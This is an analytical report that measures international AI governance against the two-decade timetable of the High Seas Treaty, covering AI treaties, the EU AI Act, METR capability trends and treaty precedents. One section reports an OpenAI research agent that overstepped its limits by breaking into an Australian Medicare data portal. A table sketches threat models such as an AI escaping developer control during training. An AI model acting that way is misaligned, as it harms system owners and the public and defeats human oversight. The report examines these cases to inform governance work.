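Quick ratification left the Commission less time to prepare. The first COP has to meet within a year of entry into force, so the sixtieth ratification, which triggered entry into force, also set the deadline for preparing the treaty's institutions. If the treaty had taken eight years to enter into force, as is typical of ocean agreements, the Commission could have worked until about 2031, though the extra time might well not have settled the delegates' disagreements.

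By April 2026 the Commission had agreed on drafts for several parts of the system, all of which the COP must still adopt. Delegates settled how to build the clearing-house platform and planned a prototype for the first COP. They approved terms for the trust fund for developing countries' delegates but left open whether it would pay for only one delegate from each country or at least one, which matters to small delegations when meetings run in parallel.

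They also completed a draft agreement with the Global Environment Facility. The COP will be able to ask the Facility to reconsider a project decision that conflicts with the COP's guidance. UNSW (2026), whose experts advise on the treaty's finances, warns that adoption of the agreement may not be automatic, because the Facility has its own council and membership.

Contributions to the budget will follow the UN's scale of assessments, with a minimum of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent for any party. Countries the UN classes as least developed will pay no more than 0.01 per cent. On a budget of $10 million a year, the minimum contribution would be $100, the most a least developed country could pay would be $1,000, and the most any party could pay would be $2.2 million. Small island states that are not classed as least developed do not have the lower cap. For the poorest members,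 then, the laws and environmental assessments the treaty requires will be a larger burden than the contribution.

The special fund is further behind. The Commission recommended a committee of 35 members to write its founding document: 12 from developed countries, 19 from developing ones, and two each for Indigenous Peoples and local communities. The committee would meet four times and report to the second COP. According to UNSW, the fund will therefore need at least two more years before it can operate.

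A January 2026 commentary noted that comparable treaty funds had taken several years to become operational, while the Loss and Damage Fund for countries harmed by climate change took 12 months (UNSW, 2026). Until the High Seas Treaty's own fund is operational, the parties need somewhere to keep developed states' compulsory payments. Those payments depend on the budget, so none can fall due until the COP adopts one.

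### What the Commission could not settle

The rules of procedure caused the most trouble, and much of the argument carried over from other negotiations. Delegates disagreed over how to count the European Union in a vote or a quorum, a recurring dispute in UN bodies. Japan, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia reserved their positions on the quorum rule. Several states wanted any party to be able to request a secret ballot. Others argued over whether to name Indigenous Peoples separately from local communities. Palau, speaking for the small island states, complained that many of the disagreements "had nothing to do with the Ocean".

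The draft rule on disputed waters lets "a State" notify the secretariat that a proposed protected area raises concerns under Article 18, but does not make clear who decides whether the article applies. Because the text refers to states and not only to parties, Russia or the United States might be able to send a notification without joining the treaty. El Salvador wanted non-parties to have a right to object. Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Egypt, India, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia reserved their positions on the rule, for differing reasons.

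Delegates also disagreed about how to change the rules later. The draft calls for consensus and, if that fails, a three-quarters majority. Some states wanted consensus alone, which would make any early mistake very hard to correct. Governments also could not agree on how the financial rules should treat parties that fall behind on their contributions. Some favoured penalties, while others favoured support.

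The Commission's co-chairs warned at the start that issues left over would not "somehow be easier" at the COP. Many of the same governments will attend, but only parties can vote, which excludes signatories that have not ratified, such as the United States. If the parties cannot agree, they can vote on most subjects, but not on adopting the rules of procedure.

### The first conference

The COP will meet at UN headquarters from 11 to 22 January 2027. Besides agreeing on the rules and the budget, the parties must choose where to base the secretariat. Belgium, Chile and China have offered to host it, and the G77 wants it in a developing country. The parties also have to appoint the expert bodies and start the committee on the special fund.

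Protected areas and impact assessments are also on the agenda, but the meeting is unlikely to create a protected area. Any proposal must first go through the Scientific and Technical Body, which will not exist until the COP sets it up. The Commission recommended annual meetings at first, so the treaty's first protected area will probably come no earlier than early 2028. That would leave two years before the deadline for protecting 30 per cent of the ocean.

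The table below covers the 22 years and two months from the General Assembly's first mandate to the opening of the conference. Ratification took about an eighth of that time, including the wait for signature and the final 120 days before entry into force. At the average pace of ocean agreements, the treaty would have entered into force in 2031. Even with instant ratification, it would have done so only in 2023, almost nineteen years after the mandate.

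| Stage | Dates | Length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to develop a treaty | November 2004 to June 2015 | 10 years 7 months | 48% |
| Preparatory talks and the wait for a conference | June 2015 to September 2018 | 3 years 2½ months | 14% |
| Treaty conference, including the pandemic | September 2018 to June 2023 | 4 years 9½ months | 22% |
| Adoption to opening for signature | June to September 2023 | 3 months | 1% |
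| Collecting 60 ratifications | September 2023 to September 2025 | 2 years | 9% |
| Fixed wait before entry into force | September 2025 to January 2026 | 4 months | 2% |
| Entry into force to first COP | January 2026 to January 2027 | 12 months | 5% |

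## The gap in international AI rules, measured against the high-seas timetable

The parties to the BBNJ Agreement will begin their first conference with a binding text. No equivalent exists for artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, governments have one AI treaty that is not yet in force, a European Union law that covers AI on the European market, and two new UN forums for advice and discussion.

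### What binds whom

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. In 2019 one committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, and from 2022 another drafted and negotiated the text. Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. The negotiation took about two years, compared with nearly five for the high-seas conference.

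Ratification has gone less well. Five signatories must ratify, three of them members of the Council, and the convention takes effect a little over three months later, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so all three required member ratifications were still missing. None of the EU's member states was on the list. Fifteen of the signatories are Council members, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four of them ratified before the end of December, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

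By early December the AI convention had been open for signature for 27 months. The BBNJ Agreement took 28 months to enter into force, with twelve times as many ratifications as the convention requires. The convention's low threshold did not make it quicker, perhaps because governments see little urgency in adopting principles that their human rights laws already partly cover.

Those principles include privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. Parties must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give affected people a way to complain. Their authorities must be able to ban particular uses. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing could interfere with rights. Each party chooses how to deal with companies. Norway and the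 EU have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". A conference of the parties will review how states carry out their duties and issue findings and recommendations.

The EU's AI Act has more force. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 2 of the Act excludes military uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Act may therefore not cover a model that an American or Chinese company uses only in its own laboratories. The Commission is like a port state, which can act against a ship that calls at its harbour but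 has little power over one that stays at sea.

The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The UN (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its annual report on the opening morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

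CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the meeting drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The meeting produced a summary written by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The recurring themes CADE lists are unequal access to AI, the capacity of developing countries, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. The list does not include inspection, limits on training or a treaty. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

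The Dialogue has roughly the standing that the high-seas Working Group had in 2006, when it could discuss the subject but not make recommendations to the Assembly. The scientific panel is an advantage the ocean talks lacked at that stage. Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are a disadvantage. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found them moving apart over the same months. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but not ratified it, and China has done neither.

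### Dangers without an inspector

National governments can regulate AI companies on their own territory, and some do. Powers to regulate AI internationally are much weaker, as a few of the dangers that most worry researchers show.

| Danger | What existing international or EU rules reach | What no worldwide body may do |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives someone the skills to make a biological weapon | Treaty law bans the weapon; the Commission may evaluate the model if it is on the EU market | Test the model before release or block its release |
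| A company's agent breaks into computers in another country | The laws of the countries concerned | Demand the company's records or order it to stop the agent |
| A system escapes its developer's control during training | Very little, since both the convention and the AI Act largely exclude research | Inspect the safeguards or halt the training |
| A company automates its own AI research faster than its staff can check the results | Very little, for the same reason | Measure the pace or require a pause |
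| An armed force relies on an AI system that it cannot control | The general law of war | Examine the system |

The Seabed Authority could at least refuse a mining contract at Lost City. No organisation has even a partial veto over most of the dangers in the table, so the governance gap is closer to the one the BBNJ Agreement's drafters found for deep-sea microbes.

AI is easier to govern than the high seas in one respect, because every AI laboratory is in the territory of a state that can inspect it and shut it down, whereas no state governs the high seas. Problems arise when a laboratory causes harm in a different state.

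### Eighty-three days to an email

This happened to Australia on a small scale in June 2026. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had an internal agent researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, and this one lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

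OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

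By those dates, news of the breach took 92 days to reach the top of the Australian government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records and another 29 to write to the agency, and the last nine passed inside the government. A legal duty to report would mainly have affected the 29 days. Shortening the 54 would have required someone to watch the agent while it worked, and the last nine were Australia's own responsibility.

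OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything, and it apologised. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An agent seeking statistics had got into a government system in about an hour, and Australia depended on the developer to disclose it. None of the international arrangements described above required OpenAI or the United States to tell Australia.

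Australia responded with plans for national legislation, due in 2027. On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Under the planned standards, companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent checks of their models, or face penalties. It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any existing law, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

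The government announced a regulator two months after first reading the email. A national regulator can make compliance a condition of doing business in Australia, which gives it leverage over any large company that wants Australian customers. It has much less leverage over a developer that doesn't want them, although that developer's agents could reach an Australian server just as easily.

### Eighty-eight months

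If a UN conference on an AI treaty opened in January 2027 and kept to the high-seas timetable, it would adopt a text in October 2031, and the treaty would enter into force in May 2034. The high-seas conference took 57 months to adopt its text, and the treaty took another 31 to enter into force.

This assumption is generous because it counts from a conference that nobody has called. The ocean talks took nearly fourteen years to reach that stage. At the same pace, counted from the first mandate, an AI treaty would enter into force in 2048.

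METR's time horizon is one way to express how much AI might change in 88 months. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though models usually finish several times faster than people.

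METR's first dataset showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's January 2026 release put the doubling time since 2023 at only 131 days, or 4.3 months, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a round figure of four months.

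| Doubling time | Doublings during negotiation (57 months) | Doublings from adoption to entry into force (31 months) | Total | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.1 | 4.4 | 12.6 | About 6,000 times |
| 131 days | 13.2 | 7.2 | 20.4 | About 1.4 million times |
| 4 months | 14.2 | 7.8 | 22 | About 4.2 million times |

The totals exaggerate the drafting problem, because negotiators can revise a text until they adopt it, and its wording starts to go out of date only then. Between adoption and entry into force, the horizon would grow about 150-fold on the 131-day trend and about 20-fold on the older seven-month trend. The totals matter more for how long the world would go without any binding rule.

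The last column should not be read as a forecast. In mid-2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Starting from that length, 12.5 doublings would give tasks of about 49 years of full-time work, and 20.4 doublings would give tasks of more than 11,000 years. Nobody could time a person on tasks that long, and even among its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The 131-day trend also rests on about three years of data, and the calculation extends it over more than seven.

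Doublings are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A count of doublings measures growth in human working time, and the relationship between that time and difficulty could change again at untested task lengths.

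The tasks are also narrow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different, and models did worse on messier work. An eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for a day.

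The doubling time has held up better than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. On the 131-day trend, a change of that size would put the total between about 18.6 and 22.7 doublings. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is just over one doubling, or about five months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

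At any of the three rates, models would change more between now and 2034 than they have since 2023, at least on tasks that a computer can mark. The illustration does not show whether their judgement or reliability would change as much.

### Whether the pace is still rising

A fixed doubling time may be too cautious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of the comparison period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating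 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. If the pace had stayed at double for all 88 months, the period would contain nearly 15 years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with about ten years at 1.4 times and about eight at 1.1 times. These multipliers do not belong in the table of doublings, because METR measured the speed-up on a different index and the 131-day trend already includes some of the faster months.

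Outsiders cannot tell which figure is right. Anthropic had the right to redact the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. No government or treaty body had a right to the same access under international law.

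Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, reads the report as a sign that AI systems might take over their own improvement in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation that could fail for reasons including bottlenecks and mistaken estimates. If it proved correct, a text adopted in 2031 would come far too late to affect that change.

Other evidence suggests a less even advance. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in those fields because answers can easily be checked automatically. Epoch AI warned that AI progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

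METR's own newer tests fit that warning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing a good test requires the kind of judgement that fully automated research would need, so the first result is evidence against the shortest timelines. But it reflects models at one point in time, and METR also cautions in the paper's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

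### What it would mean for AI to outrun a treaty

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the inference that rapid progress in AI models will have equally rapid effects. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital, for example, must retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable before a better model changes how it treats patients. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones.

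On this view, 20 doublings of the time horizon would not mean 20 doublings of anything a treaty needs to govern. The history of seabed mining gives this some support, since the industry had still not appeared more than a decade after governments wrote rules for it. If governments had judged urgency by what engineers could build, they would have been badly wrong.

The argument is strongest for effects that depend on wide adoption, such as changes to employment, schooling or public services. If those take decades, a treaty that became law in 2034 could still shape them. The argument is weaker where a single actor can cause the harm. The agent that entered the Medicare portal needed a vulnerable server and an internet connection, and it could use them without Australia adopting anything. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would not have to wait for organisations to change either. AI companies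 are also the organisations best placed to reorganise their work around AI, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence about the speed of their own research.

Slow institutions can also hold back the defence. The day and a half that the email sat unread and the nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office were organisational delays that protected nobody. Kapoor and his co-authors urge institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position is therefore not an argument for waiting, even though it weakens the claim that model progress alone sets the deadline.

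Some treaty duties would also age much faster than others. A limit tied to a particular test score could be obsolete before it became law, whereas a duty to tell another country that an agent has broken into its computers would still make sense whatever the model's time horizon. The high-seas negotiators faced a mild version of this problem with gene sequences and extended their text to cover them. The Council of Europe tried to avoid it by making its convention technology-neutral. That should help the text last, but it also means the convention sets no specific limit on what a company may build.

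## What could make an AI agreement faster or slower than the high-seas treaty

A UN conference on AI would follow the high-seas timetable of 88 months only if it met similar obstacles. No published study appears to apply the BBNJ Agreement's history to AI at length, so any judgement about whether it would is an inference from two separate records. Writers on AI governance usually look elsewhere for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys comparisons with nuclear control, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* turns to the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists UNCLOS in only one row of a table, alongside aviation and shipping conventions, and draws from that row a general lesson about common standards and continuous oversight.

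### Seven points of comparison

| | High seas | Advanced AI | Likely effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that matter most | Any 60 could bring the treaty into force | The United States and China | Fewer to persuade, but no substitute for either |
| Where the activity happens | Thousands of ships on waters that no state controls | A few companies on national territory, using scarce chips | Faster |
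| Existing bodies | 52 organisations figured in the talks | Few with binding powers | Less territory to defend, but no experienced body to write a text |
| Rivalry | Real, but the treaty could work without Russia or the United States | A direct contest between the two essential states | Slower |
| Military value | Modest | High, and the same models serve armies and businesses | Slower |
| Checking compliance | Each government reports on its own projects | Inspectors could count chips, but research is hard to see | Slower to negotiate, perhaps stronger afterwards |
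| Visible disaster | None, only gradual damage | Incidents with limited direct harm so far | Could change quickly |

Needing fewer states may not make an AI agreement quicker. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China. The institute's researchers fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. An AI treaty without the United States or China would miss much of the technology it was meant to govern, so either country could in effect veto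 it. No state had such a veto over the high-seas treaty once the conference had adopted its text.

Rivalry does not always discourage countries from joining a treaty. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that China gained a strong diplomatic position by ratifying the high seas treaty while the United States remained outside. But a government can gain prestige from an ocean treaty while giving up little power, whereas an AI agreement would limit something that both countries regard as a source of power. The political climate has also worsened since 2023. Lynda Goldsworthy, who studies Antarctic governance at the University of Tasmania, told Dialogue Earth that events under President Trump had strained her usual optimism about ocean agreements.

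Military uses caused less trouble for the high-seas treaty because Article 4 of the BBNJ Agreement leaves out warships and military aircraft. Even so, *National Security Challenges to Implementing the BBNJ Regime on Marine Genetic Resources* warns that problems with the rules on genetic material may delay ratification. AI negotiators could adopt a similar exemption, as the Council of Europe did for national defence, and would probably finish sooner. But a government could then avoid the treaty by moving a project to its defence ministry.

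AI development is easier to inspect because it depends on specialised chips. Companies need thousands of them to train the most capable models, and only a few manufacturers can make them. Scher and colleagues would therefore require anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, to keep them in a monitored facility. Research on better algorithms needs no such hardware, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

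According to Mongabay (2026), the high seas treaty also needs credible monitoring to succeed, but its negotiators could leave much of the detail until later. Two rivals who each feared losing an AI race would want the inspection system settled before they signed. Negotiating that system would lengthen the talks, although the resulting agreement could be easier to enforce than the high seas treaty.

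### Slow to build and hard to bend

Speed also depends on how much authority governments want to give a new body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked what the history of other treaties implies about putting AI under a single global institution. They contrast trade, most of which comes under the World Trade Organization (WTO), with environmental law, which has hundreds of separate agreements.

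Their first objection to a central body is that it is slow. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26 per cent after eight months of talks. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The later round also covered subjects such as services and intellectual property, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference.

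Cihon and colleagues add that rules for new technology tend to be delayed when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments. Both are true of AI. During long negotiations, the leading developers can establish practices that later rules have to accommodate.

Their other objection is that a central body may be unable to adapt when its subject changes. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules. Lobbying is also easier when there is only one institution to influence. If a flagship AI body failed in public, governments might distrust better proposals that came later. If there were many bodies, all of them would have to fail at once to do the same damage.

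There are also substantial arguments for centralising. Trade law became so powerful under the WTO that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking it. Separate bodies can also work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments took decades to correct this by amendment. A single forum is also cheaper to attend than several, which matters most to small countries.

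The high-seas treaty's history only partly supports the claim that more ambitious treaties take longer. The BBNJ Agreement created a fairly weak central body, yet governments spent about half of the 21-year process deciding whether to negotiate. They could spend as long arguing over a modest AI treaty as over an ambitious one. Modesty probably helped more with ratification, since the BBNJ Agreement gathered its ratifications much faster than the Kyoto Protocol did.

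Cihon and colleagues think the outcome depends on design. They expect AI governance to stay fragmented for some time, and recommend tracking whether the separate bodies contradict each other and whether they cooperate and fill gaps. They wrote before the current generation of AI models, but governance has stayed fragmented, as they forecast.

### Treaties that came quickly

Governments can make a treaty within months. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, governments adopted that convention on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October. It sets up a system for warning other countries of accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect and now has 136 parties.

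The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, attributes the speed to several causes. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident, which made clear that countries needed a duty to warn their neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had reactor experts and treaty drafters on its staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The subject was also narrow, since governments only had to agree to share information and could keep their reactors.

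Other accidents with some of these features led to much less international action. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation and led mainly to reforms inside the United States. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone came 13 years after the first scientific warning, but only two and a half years after governments concluded a framework agreement. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone layer. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments concluded the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the layer, and the same year researchers reported a hole over the Antarctic. Governments adopted the protocol,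 which set binding limits, in September 1987. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and had dropped its opposition, and the Reagan administration supported a strong treaty.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months because its supporters left the usual UN forum, where progress was slow, and negotiated with whichever governments were willing. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The same method would be much less useful for AI, because the unwilling states might include those with the most advanced models.

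The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows that a disaster doesn't guarantee a quick treaty. Members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, and finished in 2025. The talks took more than three years even though the organization was long established and the pandemic had already killed millions. The agreement gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and the United States stayed out. Governments also left unresolved how to share pathogens and the benefits derived from them, a dispute very like the one over marine genes. The Option Space suggests that tension between the United States and China contributed to these difficulties, along with disagreement about where the virus came from. Similar tension and disagreement about the cause would probably follow a serious AI accident.

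The author uses such cases to identify five conditions under which a disaster tends to produce a treaty: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready. The author calls this list a rough map, and a handful of famous cases cannot show how much each condition matters.

The Medicare breach of June 2026 met two of the conditions, because OpenAI acknowledged that its agent was responsible and the harm crossed a border. But no international body had the standing to draft a response, and the direct harm was small. Australia turned to national regulation, much as the United States had after Three Mile Island. A larger accident might have a less obvious cause. If an AI system shut down power grids in several countries, investigators might disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it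 or someone who misused it.

The Chernobyl case suggests that the fastest AI treaty would require governments to warn each other about dangerous incidents. States could agree to this without first settling how dangerous advanced AI is, though in Australia's case it would have removed only part of the delay.

### What the shortcuts would save

Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general duties and a Conference of the Parties, then negotiate specific rules in additional treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that this may be the most workable model for AI. Vague duties could bring American allies and the countries closer to China into one system before they split into rival ones. Governments could also wait to write detailed limits until they understood the technology better.

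The climate convention shows that a framework treaty can be agreed quickly while binding commitments take much longer. Governments negotiated it in 15 months, from February 1991 to May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding targets for cutting emissions, did not take effect until 2005, 14 years after the talks opened. Protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect 10 and 21 years after their parent treaty. The Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent treaty, but substitute technology was available, which is true of few subjects. The BBNJ Agreement specifies duties under UNCLOS and took effect 31 years after it.

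One reason for these gaps, according to Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar whom Villalobos and Maas cite, is that states choose a framework when they are deadlocked on specifics, then face the same deadlock over the protocols. Villalobos and Maas would reduce the delay with a hybrid treaty that has firm rules wherever governments already agree, a list of protocols to negotiate by set dates, and some means of checking compliance from the start. They would also reward members with market access or a share of AI's benefits. Each addition would make the treaty more useful but give negotiators more to agree on.

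The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* notes that small clubs such as the G7 often move faster because their members are already fairly aligned. The United States and China are not, and a negotiation between two rivals can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on START, the treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982 and signed it in 1991. The ten governments that protected the central Arctic Ocean wrote their text in two years, but none of them had a fishery there to lose.

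States left out of the drafting may also refuse to join. Villalobos and Maas cite the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe negotiated. India declined to sign it, and Brazil stayed out until 2022, partly because neither had taken part in the talks.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty, under which governments would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would test these models during development. The treaty is conditional because governments would have to ensure a pause in development only if an institute found an unacceptable risk.

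Governments that disagree about the danger could accept such a treaty sooner than a ban, because signing it would not stop any project. The disagreement would return when an institute had to interpret its tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also report the argument that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The high seas treaty has a similar weakness, because it lets governments screen their own projects. The AI proposal would be stricter because a public institute would make the judgement instead of the developer, though the institute might belong to the developer's own government.

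A low threshold for entry into force would save less time than it might seem. If the BBNJ Agreement had needed 30 ratifications instead of 60, it would have taken effect less than four months earlier, because most of the second 30 came within a few weeks of the first. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications and still doesn't have them. A lower threshold helps when a few governments are eager to ratify and the others are just busy with other matters, as after Chernobyl. An AI agreement that took effect without the United States and China would have little to regulate, but requiring both to ratify would let either one prevent it from taking effect.

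Provisional application, in which governments follow a treaty before it binds them, could shorten the wait between adoption and entry into force, which lasted 31 months for the high seas treaty. Countries applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for 47 years, until the WTO replaced it, though they could keep some older laws that conflicted with its rules. Such limits are usual because officials can do only what existing national law allows. Governments could probably report AI incidents to one another at once, but many would need a new law before they could order a company to stop training a model.

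The ocean talks might have finished several years sooner if supporters had used majority voting to open negotiations well before 2015. Three of the five governments still unconvinced that year have since joined, so an early vote might not have driven them away permanently, although they joined a text they had helped to weaken.

Outvoting the United States or China at the start of an AI treaty would gain little. Majority voting would be more useful once the treaty was in force, to prevent deadlocks like the one that has blocked new reserves in the Southern Ocean since 2016. The Institute for Law & AI lists the choice between consensus and majority decisions among the open questions for any AI body.

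An AI conference could open with a draft treaty text, which the high-seas conference did not have. Scher and colleagues have already published a full draft with commentary and a plan for introducing it in stages. They say the political will to adopt it does not exist, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

A draft AI agreement already exists, but governments may not use it. The text by Scher and colleagues would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations, a level some models had already passed by 2025, and its executive council would begin with only the United States and China. Many governments do not share the fear of extinction behind the proposal. In the high-seas talks, China and Russia objected in 2022 even to a draft by the conference's elected president. A text from a campaigning institute would be more useful as a source of inspection clauses than as the basis for negotiation.

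### Many institutions instead of one

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies like those that already govern the sea, and doubt that governments will create one main institution. Some bodies would assess the science, and others would set standards, share AI's benefits or deal with security threats. Membership could vary by subject, so willing countries would not have to wait for the rest. Klein and Patrick write that treaties "will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term", and that early progress will depend on non-binding agreements and shared norms.

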